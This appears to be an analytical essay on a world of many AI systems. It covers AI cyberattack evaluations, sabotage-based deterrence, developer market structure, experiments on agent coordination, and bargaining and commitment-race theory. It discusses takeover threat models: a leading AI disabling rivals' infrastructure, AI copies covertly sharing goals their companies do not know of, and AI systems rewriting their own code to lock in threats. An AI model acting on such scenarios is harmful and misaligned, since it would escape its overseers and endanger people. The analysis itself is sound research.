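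Recent tests show that AI is becoming much better at attacking computer networks. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. An earlier OpenAI model never succeeded. No model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network before April.

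The institute had switched off the models' safeguards. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching, and a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The model's fastest run took just over five hours. This suggests that an attack on an unwatched network can be quick, but a rival AI system would be watching and could respond.

AI also helps defenders. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) studied large US technology firms that received early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model skilled at finding software flaws. These firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, compared with Chinese and Russian firms without access, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Attackers exploited a smaller share of the flaws within a month of disclosure, but the number they exploited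 did not change.

Mosk's results also show why access to the model matters. Firms that had it probably had shorter defence times, a benefit that firms in other countries did not get. A leader that planned to disable its rivals would have no reason to share its best defensive tools with them.

Defenders may also be slower to use the tools they have. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI to favour attackers because defenders can't yet use it as freely. Engineers can't shut down some power and water systems to repair them, so known flaws can remain for years. An attacker could exploit these flaws to cut off a rival's electricity instead of attacking the rival directly.

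People could reduce this danger by building defences early. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) describes the present as a limited opportunity to strengthen protections before advanced attack tools become widely available. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, a defence that is ready before the second system finishes its takeoff has a negative defence time, which can offset the lag. In the first numerical case, the defence would have to be ready at least 54 days before the second system's takeoff ends.

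### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments might stop the leading AI system before it was ready to attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states deter one another from trying to dominate through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed.

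Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state has reason to fear a rival's superintelligence project whether it succeeds or fails. If the rival builds a superintelligence and controls it, the rival may be able to dictate terms to everyone else. If the rival loses control of it, everyone is in danger. The threatened state could secretly interfere with training or, as a last resort, attack the rival's data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position, because large data centres are relatively easy to sabotage.

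"Superintelligence Strategy" warns most strongly about a project in which AI does all the research needed to improve AI. It gives the example of 10,000 copies of an AI that matches a top AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if the copies sped up overall progress only tenfold, they would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

A slower takeoff gives a government more time to sabotage the leading AI project. Takeoff time cancels out in a race between two AI systems, but a government can act without waiting for its own AI to take off. It succeeds if it can notice and sabotage the project in less time than the leader needs to take off and attack. Suppose the government needs 30 days to notice the project and 20 to sabotage it, for a total of 50, and the leader's attack takes 6 days. If takeoff lasts 60 days, the government has 66 days and stops the leader. If takeoff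 lasts 20 days, it has only 26 and is too late.

To keep deterrence stable, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states explain in advance how they would respond to different threats, let others see what happens in their data centres, and build those data centres far from cities. Making data centres more transparent conflicts with the argument that uncertainty about who leads discourages attacks. A government needs to know who is ahead to sabotage the right project, but the leading system could learn from the same information that an attack would work.

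Noticing the project may be the hardest part. Satellites can detect a new data centre but not a better algorithm. METR was confident that the recent acceleration at Anthropic did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training, so a government that only counted chips would have missed it. Governments might also disagree about which advances justified sabotage, and a project could continue just below the threshold for it.

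The threat has to be believable as well. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not. A government might similarly hesitate to attack another nuclear power's data centres, especially if it wasn't sure what they were used for. Covert sabotage carries less risk of war, but it may only delay a project.

Hendrycks and colleagues designed their proposal for a few powerful states. If thirty players could sabotage one another, mistakes would be more common. Suppose each of a leader's 29 rivals has a 1% chance per year of attacking because of a false alarm. The chance of at least one such attack is then about 25% a year. And if sabotage is easy for governments, it may also be easy for the leading AI, which could sabotage its rivals first.

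### Evidence that would settle the question

Comparing the best internal models of all the leading developers on the same day would give a much better estimate of the lag. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published loss curves, but OpenAI measured its loss on internal code. Measuring each developer's loss on the same unseen text would make the curves easier to compare, and testing finished models would capture progress that loss doesn't measure.

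The pace of future progress will help distinguish the explanations for the recent acceleration. If AI is already speeding up AI research, progress at Anthropic or OpenAI should accelerate again, even without a new training method or a surge in computing power. If nostalgebraist and gw are right, each company's progress should return to a steady pace once it has caught up on delayed improvements.

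Tests of attack and defence need an active defender. Evaluators could have one AI system attack a network while another defends it, first with equally capable systems and then with the attacker given a lead of one, three or six months. This would show how the attacker's chance of success changes with its lead. Repeating the attack on networks with different software would show whether success against one makes success against the others more likely. If it usually does, having 29 rivals would be little safer than having one.

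Such tests could more easily show that a takeover was possible than rule it out. The leading system might find an attack that weaker systems had never tried, and evaluators can't test a defence against one that nobody has discovered.

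## If no system pulls ahead, how many separate players would there be?

If the first very capable AI system can't disable its rivals, more than one player will remain, but there could be two or two thousand. The number affects how they behave, as it did in the pool game.

### From "not one" to "many"

A short argument concludes that there would be many players. If no single system can become superintelligent fast enough to outrun all the others, then three or four systems can't do so either. Superintelligence will therefore spread widely or fail to appear at all, in which case billions of people or other agents will remain the most capable. The argument makes a world of many systems likely if there is no single winner, but not certain. It has three premises:

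1. No system can gain superintelligence fast enough to outrun every other system.
2. Whatever prevents one system from doing this also prevents a small group from leaving everyone else behind.
3. The systems that keep up remain separate players.

People usually support the first premise by arguing that progress gets harder. Many computational problems get much harder as they grow, and some economists argue that research in general takes more and more effort to produce the same progress. The recent accelerations at OpenAI and Anthropic count against this premise if AI caused them, but much less if they came from delayed improvements.

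The second premise is weaker. If no system can pull ahead of all the others, at least one rival keeps up with the leader, but the rest may not. Three companies could stay level with one another while a fourth, with a tenth of their computing power, falls further behind every year. Diminishing returns slow the leaders, but that helps the fourth company only if it can afford to make the same advances.

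Falling costs give the second premise some support. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. If progress at the top eventually stopped, almost everyone could afford the same abilities. While progress continues, most people can afford only the abilities that the leaders had a few years earlier. The argument is therefore more reliable for the period after progress stops than for the years before.

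Paul Christiano has said that by default he expects a world full of many superintelligent systems. He also expects the world to become coordinated enough to be described as a single entity, but only long after people first build such systems. His prediction is about the number of systems, not the number of players, so it would be right even if the only players were five companies that each ran millions of superintelligent systems.

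### How fixed costs limit the number of firms

A simple economic model shows how an industry can have very few firms even when none is dominant. Anyone is free to enter, and firms keep doing so as long as they can cover their costs. Each firm pays a fixed cost *F*, such as the cost of developing an AI model, however much it sells.

Suppose *n* identical firms sell the same product, and the price falls by 1 for every extra unit they sell in total. Let *m* be the difference between the highest price any buyer would pay and the cost of producing one unit. If each firm chooses the most profitable quantity given what the others sell, it sells *m*/(*n* + 1) units and earns *m*/(*n* + 1) on each. Its earnings before the fixed cost are therefore *S*/(*n* + 1)², where *S* = *m*² measures the size of the market. Each new rival reduces both the number of units a firm sells and what it earns on each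 one.

A firm covers its fixed cost if *S*/(*n* + 1)² is at least *F*, so the market can support at most √(*S*/*F*) − 1 firms, rounded down. The table shows this maximum when *S* is 1,000.

| Fixed cost | Firms the market supports | Each firm's earnings before the fixed cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 2 | 111 |
| 250 | 1 | 250 |

A third firm would reduce each firm's earnings to 62.5, below the fixed cost of 100, so all three would lose money. This is true even though the two existing firms are equally strong and neither does anything to keep others out. The market would have to be a hundred times as large to support thirty firms at that cost.

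The number also changes over time. Suppose the market starts with room for nine firms, and *S* then triples every year while *F* quadruples. After five years there is room for only three, although the market is 243 times as large.

The exact numbers depend on how firms compete. If they sell identical products and compete on price alone, two firms will push the price down to the cost of making each additional unit, so neither can recover its fixed cost and only one survives. If their products differ, each can keep some customers at a higher price, and more firms can survive. Collusion can also let more firms survive. With a fixed cost of 10, twenty-five firms could survive by sharing a monopolist's profit, compared with nine if they competed.

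Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar argument in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He expects AI to resemble cloud computing, which has "three, maybe four" main companies because entry is so expensive. A newcomer might have to spend $100 billion and match the existing companies' skills, and its arrival would reduce the profits it hoped to share. Amodei thinks AI models differ from one another more than cloud services do, which by this argument would leave room for more companies.

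He also said his prediction might fail if AI models learn to build new AI models, because the ability to make them could then spread throughout the economy. This would greatly reduce the cost of expertise, although a newcomer would still need chips and electricity.

### The leading developers in late 2026

A handful of companies build the most powerful AI systems. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated how much computing power five leading developers used at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026).

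| Developer | Best estimate (millions of H100s) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The largest of the five developers had less than three times as much as the smallest, so by this measure none was far ahead of the others. Each has to take the others seriously, but five is far fewer than the tens of players in a multi-agent scenario.

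The cost of staying in this group has risen quickly. In 2024, Epoch AI forecast that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, which only the best-funded organisations could afford. Companies' total spending on computing is now far higher. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025.

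Part of this money pays for answering customers' requests, and that part rises with sales. In 2025 OpenAI split its computing power about equally between serving customers and developing models. If it did the same in 2026, it would spend about $25 billion on development that year, and a new competitor would have to spend nearly that much before it had any customers.

Control of the chips is concentrated too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic and Google through SpaceXAI, also rents computing power to both.

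A developer that rents its computers is less independent than one that owns them, because in a conflict the owner could cut it off. Anthropic may be trying to reduce this dependence. It plans to set up its own data centres and to spend up to $567 billion on computing, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that a large part of the world's AI computing power was not used by the top developers, so new developers could still find chips to rent.

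### Followers and copying

Many other developers are close behind the leaders. According to Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed models in the first part of 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the gap in computer attack and defence was six to seven months in October.

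Whether these followers count as comparable players depends on how much a few months matter. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.5 months, as METR found in early 2026, a leader four months ahead can complete tasks about 2.2 times as long as a follower can, and a leader seven months ahead can complete tasks four times as long. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth.

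A model can also be dangerous without matching the leading ones. GLM 5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox web browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. Anyone who downloads such a model can use it, so many more groups can cause serious harm than can build a frontier model.

Followers save money by learning what worked for the leaders. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about a tenth went into the final training runs of the models it released, and most of the rest went into experiments. If a competitor could skip everything except the final training runs, its cost would fall to about a tenth. In the free-entry model, cutting every firm's fixed cost from 100 to 10 raises the number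 of firms from two to nine.

Real followers don't save nearly that much. Denain and Wu also looked at two Chinese companies' spending on computing for development, each over about a year. MiniMax spent $141 million, about 23% of it on final training runs, and Z.ai spent $216 million, about 12% of it on final training runs. MiniMax's higher share fits the idea that followers need fewer experiments, but Z.ai's does not, and both companies spent most of the money on other work.

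Developers can also take a shortcut called distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic says MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models for this purpose. How much distillation helps depends on the new model's size, measured in parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts. The Chinese company DeepSeek used its R1 model to train smaller ones. On a test of difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

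Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that distillation probably shrinks a tenfold gap in computing power severalfold but does not close it. Other forms of copying help less, partly because the leaders can copy from followers too. Even a company that learned a rival's methods on the day of release might need three months to train its own model, while the rival kept improving. The leaders could also stop selling access to their best models.

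In late 2026, about five developers are at or near the front, and a larger group is several months behind. This fits the free-entry model better than the conclusion that superintelligence must be either widespread or absent. But the gap has stayed small enough that if the leaders slowed down, more developers could quickly catch up.

### Two or three coalitions

Even if thirty developers could afford to compete, they might form a few large coalitions. Suppose each makes one useful invention a year and shares it only with its allies. A developer on its own can use one new invention a year, while a member of a group of ten can use ten. With groups of sixteen, ten and four, members of the two smaller groups would each get more inventions by joining the largest. Some people therefore expect two or three coalitions of nearly equal strength, and each coalition's members might later merge into one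 system.

The usual reply is that companies can use one another's inventions without being allies, by buying products or paying for licences, and that keeping inventions secret is expensive. If most companies traded this way, the largest coalition would look much like today's world economy. A coalition also has more trouble keeping its inventions from outsiders as it grows, because each new member brings more people who might leak or sell them.

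Coalitions do not always reduce the number of players. Thirty systems in two alliances may act like two players when the alliances confront each other and like thirty when the members divide the gains. A system that can leave its alliance still makes its own choices, and the other members have to keep offering it enough to make staying worthwhile.

### What counts as one player

The number of AI systems is a poor guide to the number of players. Epoch AI estimates that the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could support between 33 million and 171 million frontier AI agents running at once. If there were 100 million agents, all copies of five companies' models, the number of players would depend on whose goals the copies pursued.

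| What the copies do | Number of players |
|---|---|
| Each copy serves a different user | Up to 100 million |
| Every copy serves the company that made it | 5 companies |
| The copies of each model share goals of their own | 5 groups of AI systems |
| The same, but two of the groups act as one | 4 groups of AI systems |

Copies of a model start with the same settings and probably have very similar values. Some people therefore argue that it makes more sense to treat millions of copies as one agent than to treat a nation as one. But copies receive different instructions and information. If one copy is buying a house for its user and another is selling it for someone else, the first negotiates for a lower price and the second for a higher one. They are separate players as long as each serves its own client.

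Copies of one AI system that work for rival companies might share a goal that neither company gave them. There would then be fewer players than companies, and the companies might not know it.

The number of companies controlling the agents affects how the agents behave. In the pool game, each unit that an agent contributes returns 0.1 units to every one of the thirty agents. If two companies control fifteen agents each, a company gets back 1.5 units for every unit its agents contribute, so both companies contribute everything. If five companies control six agents each, a company gets back only 0.6 units, so it keeps what it has, even though all five would end up with more if they all contributed.

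A practical way to tell whether several agents form one player is to see if one will accept a loss when another gains more. The agents in a company of fifteen would do this in the pool game, but a department that protects its own budget at its company's expense would not.

Genewein and colleagues describe how separate AI systems could combine into what philosophers call a group agent. A fully automated company, for example, might have beliefs and aims that differ from those of the AI systems inside it. The researchers suggest that such groups could solve problems that no member could solve alone, much as a research institute can do work that no single scientist could.

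They consider two ways of organising these groups. In the first, prices and auctions coordinate large numbers of AI agents, each responding to its own incentives. In the second, a central system collects information and directs the rest. Human organisations need layers of managers because one person can talk to only so many others, but an AI chief executive might communicate directly with every employee. Central control would be easiest if all the workers were copies of one system.

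A market of AI systems could contain millions of separate players, while a centrally directed group would count as one player. Either could be superintelligent as a whole even if each member had only human-level ability. This complicates the argument that superintelligence must be either widespread or absent, because one well-organised group might be superintelligent even though its members are no more capable than the systems outside it.

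Genewein and colleagues leave open how much groups of near-identical agents gain from working together. Human groups benefit from members with different skills. Copies can divide the work and finish sooner, but they may all miss the same things. In his interview with Patel, Amodei similarly doubted that three or four companies' models would keep one another in check if they were all derived from the same thing.

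### Fifty agents and two roads

AI agents can act alike even when they are separate players with no common plan. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had groups of fifty AI agents choose between two identical roads every day. In the main experiment, every agent used the same small OpenAI model. A trip took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes multiplied by the share of agents on that road, so if the agents split evenly, each trip took 60 minutes.

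Each agent had access to its own recent travel times and was instructed to consider how others might react to the same information. The researchers varied the message that all the agents received each morning.

| Message to all agents | Average travel time |
|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 minutes |
| The name of yesterday's less crowded road | 64 minutes |
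| The name of that road, and a warning that others may switch to it | 95 minutes |

Without a message, nearly all the agents switched roads every day and moved the traffic jam with them. With the warning, about 96% used the same road. Most stayed on it, apparently because they expected everyone else to leave. This pattern lasted until the experiment ended after 100 rounds.

When 47 agents used one road and three used the other, those on the crowded road took about 95 minutes. Any one of them could have switched and taken 26 minutes, so the split was not an equilibrium. The switch would also have lowered the group's average time, so this was not a social dilemma.

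Agents that chose by tossing a coin would have averaged 60.8 minutes. Warning only some of the agents also helped. In groups of twenty, the average was 71 minutes when everyone received yesterday's travel times, 65 when five agents received the warning instead, and 95 when all twenty did.

Twelve groups of twenty people, by contrast, stayed close to an even split whether or not they received the warning. In groups with fifteen AI agents and five people, the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided, and averaged 44 minutes compared with 80 for the agents. A population of similar AI systems may therefore be easy for others to exploit, even if each system is capable.

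The result depends on the model. Claude Haiku and Gemini models also became less likely to take the recommended road after the warning, but they didn't all settle on one road. The original model didn't either when the researchers let it reason for longer.

### Nine jobs and two servers

More reasoning did not always help in a second experiment. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each agent one job to finish on either of two servers before a deadline. Server A had broken down and recovered, but the official status report still listed it as unavailable. The agents could not communicate or see one another's current choices.

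In the final round, nine jobs remained. Server A could complete six and server B two, so the group could finish eight. The researchers showed every agent a record of a successful job on server A, which proved it was working again. With four of the five models they tested, nearly all the agents then chose A, so they finished about six jobs and left B idle. The four included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, both set to reason at medium effort.

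Each agent's choice was a sensible reading of the evidence, but the combined result was poor. If the other eight all chose A, an agent had a two-in-three chance of success there and would have been certain to succeed at B. Agents running the fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, made the opposite mistake, favouring the smaller server and finishing only 4.9 jobs on average.

Agents that can't communicate can still do better by choosing at random. If each of the nine chose A with probability 0.74, they would finish 7.4 jobs on average. The researchers made this kind of split easier by giving each agent a number between 0 and 1, without saying what it was for. They compared groups where all nine agents had the same number with groups where the numbers differed.

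| Model | Jobs finished with no number | With the same number | With different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

In a related test, Sol's agents never chose server B if their number was below 0.7, but usually chose it if the number was higher. Agents with different numbers split between the servers, while agents with the same number tended to choose the same one. The share that chose A was almost identical whether the agents' numbers were the same or different. Claude Haiku 5.5 chose A whatever its number, so this solution doesn't work for every model.

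### Choosing alike is different from agreeing

The agents in these experiments acted alike because they were similar and received similar information. In an agreement, each party does its part because the others have promised to do theirs, and may stop if they break that promise. The nine agents at the servers had made no promises and didn't know what each other was doing.

An agreement can also assign different roles. If fifty drivers could agree, twenty-five would take each road, and nine agents with a plan would send two to server B. Identical agents with identical information can't divide themselves this way unless they choose at random or something distinguishes them.

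An investigator could tell whether agents have an agreement or are merely similar by changing what one of them knows. If they have an agreement, an agent that learns another has broken it should change its behaviour. If they are merely similar, news of a broken promise should make no difference, but giving them different information about the problem itself may be enough to make them act differently. The distinction matters to regulators because companies whose AI systems all raise prices at once may have formed a cartel or may just have bought the same software.

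Choosing alike can help a group as well as harm it. In the earlier example, resisting an aggressor required at least sixteen of the thirty systems to join. Suppose each system has a 60% chance of joining. If they decide independently, at least sixteen will join about 82% of the time, but if they all make the same choice, that falls to 60%. If each system instead has a 40% chance of joining, independent systems succeed about 10% of the time, and systems that all make the same choice succeed 40% of the time. An agreement that named sixteen members would do better than either, provided that all sixteen kept it.

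## Could many AI systems make agreements and keep them?

AI systems that stay separate would have to settle the terms of any agreement, and each would need a reason to expect the others to keep it. The theory of war is useful here because rival states also bargain without a higher authority to enforce their agreements.

### The bargaining model of war

War destroys things that both sides want. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational opponents would ever fight, since they could agree in advance how to divide what they both wanted and avoid that destruction.

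Suppose systems A and B both claim a prize of 20 units. A would win a war with a probability of 0.9, and each side would lose 1 unit in the fighting. A can then expect 17 units from war (0.9 × 20 − 1), and B can expect 1 (0.1 × 20 − 1). Any peaceful split that gives A between 17 and 19 units is better for both than war.

More generally, let *p* be A's chance of winning, and let *c*ᴬ and *c*ᴮ be A's and B's losses from the fighting itself, as fractions of the prize's value. Both sides prefer peace if A's share is between *p* − *c*ᴬ and *p* + *c*ᴮ. This range is as wide as their combined losses, so more destructive weapons make more deals acceptable to both sides.

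The model assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake and that the sides can divide the prize however they like. Bostrom's AI, which cares only about the total resources it can expect to control, meets the first assumption because it would prefer 18 units for certain to a war worth 17 on average. Fearon then asked why opponents might fail to reach a deal that both prefer to war.

### Secrets and bluffing

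Bargaining can end in war because each side knows things about itself that the other doesn't. Suppose B's cost of war is either 0.5 or 1.5 units, and only B knows which. A makes one final demand. If A demands 18.5 units, B accepts either way. If A demands 19.5, B accepts only if its cost is 1.5. Otherwise B fights, and A gets 17. The higher demand is better for A on average if A thinks there is more than a 60% chance that B's cost is high. A may therefore knowingly accept a risk of war of up to 40%.

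B can't remove this risk by saying it would lose little by fighting, because it would have a reason to say so even if it would lose a lot. It could prove its strength by revealing its weapons and plans, but that might make them less effective.

Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. The Russians would not have believed Japan if it had simply announced this, and explaining the plan of attack would have helped them defeat the attack.

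More capable AI systems might find it easier to agree on who would win a fight, but they could still end up fighting because they hide information from each other, and greater intelligence doesn't remove the incentive to do that.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

Two sides may know everything about each other and still be unable to trust a deal. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a duel but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help, because whoever is shot can't retaliate later.

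In the example of A and B, suppose A's chance of winning is 0.95 if it strikes first and 0.8 if B does. A will attack unless it gets at least 18 units (0.95 × 20 − 1), and B will attack unless it gets at least 3 (0.2 × 20 − 1). Together they need 21 units, but there are only 20, so no split can prevent an attack. This happens whenever the advantage of striking first, here 15 percentage points, exceeds their combined losses from fighting, here 10% of the prize.

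Fearon doubts that this problem has often caused wars by itself. In 1914, European leaders saw a large advantage in striking first, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks the problem mainly narrows the range of possible deals, which makes other problems more dangerous. It could matter more among AI systems if one cyberattack could permanently disable a rival.

A similar problem arises when one side is becoming stronger. Suppose A and B divide 20 units a year for three years. A war would settle the division for all the remaining years, but each side would lose 1 unit by fighting it. B has an even chance of winning this year but only a 10% chance from next year on.

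1. If B fights now, it can expect 29 units (0.5 × 60 − 1).
2. If B waits, it can expect only 3 units from fighting over the last two years (0.1 × 40 − 1), so A has no reason to leave it more than that.
3. Even if A gives B all 20 units this year, B ends up with 23, so it attacks now.

A promise of 10 units a year would give each side 30 units, better than the 29 each expects from war. But once A is stronger, nothing forces it to keep the promise. B attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect A to attack. Fearon points out that a rising power may therefore gain by giving up some of its new strength. A fast-improving AI system could, for example, hand some of its computing power to its rival.

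Such transfers can endanger the side that makes them. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, largely because it expected Stalin to use the advantage to demand more. Fearon found that this problem leads to war only if even the smallest possible concession would greatly change the balance of power. Computing power is easy to hand over in small amounts, so it may be a safer concession than a unique weapon or a critical chip factory.

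### Stakes that the sides can't divide

Some prizes, such as a throne or control of a unique machine, seem impossible to share. Fearon thinks such prizes are the weakest of his three explanations for war, because one side can usually compensate the other with something else. The two sides can also take turns or hold a lottery. He notes that Mafia bosses have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

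A lottery works only if the loser accepts the result. Suppose A and B agree to give A a 90% chance of the whole prize, which would spare both of them the losses of a war. If B loses the draw, it has nothing, but a war would still be worth 1 unit to it on average. B therefore fights unless something makes the result binding.

### Racing to commit first

A system that could make unbreakable promises might solve these problems, but it could also use such promises to demand more. For example, in the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other must swerve or crash.

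In the original example, A could rewrite its own code to fight rather than accept less than 18.9 units. If B learns of this before committing itself, its best response is to accept the remaining 1.1. B could instead have committed first to accepting no less than 2.9, leaving A with 17.1. But if each commits before learning what the other has done, their demands add up to 21.8 units, more than the 20 available, and they fight.

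Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argued that this gives AI systems a reason to commit as early as possible. They would do better as a group if they all learned more first, but each gains by committing before the others. A system might therefore bind itself permanently while it still knows little about its rivals or bargaining.

In one of his examples, two AI systems separately decide to resist and punish any rival that makes unfair demands. One judges fairness by the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When the two systems meet years later, each regards the other as a bully and they go to war.

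These standards can differ even in simple cases. Suppose A and B divide 10 units of energy, but A can use at most 5. Under the Nash solution, each gets 5. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, A gets 3.3 and B gets 6.7, because B could use all 10 units, twice as much as A could. If each insists on the standard that favours it, their demands add up to 11.7 units, more than the 10 available.

One objection to worrying about commitment races is that very capable systems would foresee the danger. Kokotajlo replies that they may make their commitments before they become that capable. Another objection is that people rarely carry out extreme threats. He answers that people can't easily bind themselves for life, whereas an AI may only have to change its code to do so. He thought commitment races might be a big problem.

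Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that AI systems might fail to reach agreements even if they become better at bargaining. Two systems with different standards of fairness could try to agree on a common one, but each possible choice would favour one of them. They would then have to bargain over the standard, and might disagree about how to do that fairly too. The same could happen if they started with different assumptions about whether a rival is bluffing.

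AI systems might acquire such standards without anyone choosing them, for example by imitating people. Human standards vary considerably. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and both get nothing if the other refuses. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that average offers by university students in Western countries were usually between 42% and 48% of the money. Across fifteen small-scale societies, average offers ranged from 25% to 57%.

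The organisation suggests that developers should coordinate before their systems meet, either by training them to bargain in compatible ways or by building one joint system. Developers may find it easier to agree than their systems would, because the developers don't yet know which standard would benefit them. But they would have to act before their systems made commitments.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, was more optimistic. It proposed that a system could resist pressure from a rival by making its own commitment before simulating the rival. A few days later, the writer reported a possibly fatal flaw in this argument, but still thought the plan might prevent a small overlap between two demands from leading to disaster.

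A waiting period could also help. If every commitment became binding only after a delay, the systems could compare their demands and withdraw any that conflicted. They would still have to agree on the rules for withdrawing, and each would want the others to withdraw first.

### When any majority can overturn a deal

An agreement among thirty systems also has to survive offers that some of them make to one another. A division is in the core if no coalition could get more for its members by acting alone. For every coalition *S*, the members' shares must therefore add up to at least *v*(*S*), the amount they can secure without help.

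Suppose thirty systems divide 30 units, and any sixteen of them can take everything. The core is then empty:

1. In any division, the sixteen systems with the smallest shares hold at most 16 units between them.
2. Those sixteen are a majority, so they can take all 30 units.
3. They can share the extra 14 or more units so that each of them is better off.

If thirty systems each start with 1 unit, for example, sixteen of them can form a coalition and split all 30 units, taking 1.875 each. The other fourteen can then form a new majority by offering 3 units each to two of the sixteen, which leaves the fourteen with about 1.7 units each. A new majority can overturn any division in the same way, even if all thirty systems are perfectly rational and have no secrets.

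The problem disappears if taking the units destroys enough of them. An equal division is in the core if a majority of sixteen can secure no more than 16 of the 30 units, so at least 14 must be lost. Strong defences could therefore stabilise a world of many systems even if they could not stop a majority from taking the units.

A division in the core can still be very unequal. Suppose every winning majority must include one particular system, perhaps because it alone makes the necessary chips. The only division in the core then gives that system all 30 units. If any other system held some of the units, the chip maker and fifteen of the remaining systems could take them.

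Binding agreements would also end the cycle. The first sixteen systems to sign an unbreakable contract could divide everything among themselves and ignore later offers. Each system would then have a reason to sign early to avoid being left out, which would create another commitment race.

The public goods game is more favourable to agreement. If all thirty systems contribute, each gets 3 units. If a coalition leaves and everyone outside it stops contributing, its members get at most 2.9 units each, even if there are 29 of them. No coalition gains by leaving under those conditions, so full contribution is in the core. But if the others keep contributing, a single system that leaves gets 3.9. Whether the agreement lasts therefore depends on how the others respond, and they can't respond in a game with only one round.

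### Repeated dealings among thirty systems

Suppose the thirty systems play the game repeatedly, and each contributes until some system keeps its unit, after which nobody contributes again. A system that keeps its unit gains 0.9 in that round, because it gets 3.9 instead of 3, but loses 2 in every later round, because it gets 1 instead of 3.

Let *δ* be the weight a system gives to the next round compared with the present one. It could reflect impatience or the chance that there will be another round. The later losses are worth 2*δ* + 2*δ*² + 2*δ*³ + … = 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*). Contributing is worthwhile if this total is at least 0.9, so *δ* must be at least 0.9/2.9, or about 0.31.

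A low weight is therefore enough, and the rule needs little memory. *Cooperation Enforcement and Collusion Resistance in Repeated Public Goods Games* (2018) analyses rules that depend only on the previous round. If the players are identical, each needs to know only how many of the others contributed.

Repetition also makes many other outcomes possible. The systems could all keep their units forever, or some could contribute less often than others. They would still have to agree on which pattern to follow, and each would prefer one in which it contributed less.

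The threat of permanent defection works less well if the systems sometimes misread each other's actions. Suppose they misread each player's action 1% of the time, independently, and all see the same readings. Even if all thirty contribute, there is a 26% chance in each round that at least one appears not to have contributed (1 − 0.99³⁰). On average, cooperation ends after about four rounds even though nobody has cheated.

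| Systems | Lowest *δ* without errors | Chance of a false alarm per round | Lowest *δ* with 1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.26 | 10% | 0.29 |
| 30 | 0.31 | 26% | 0.42 |
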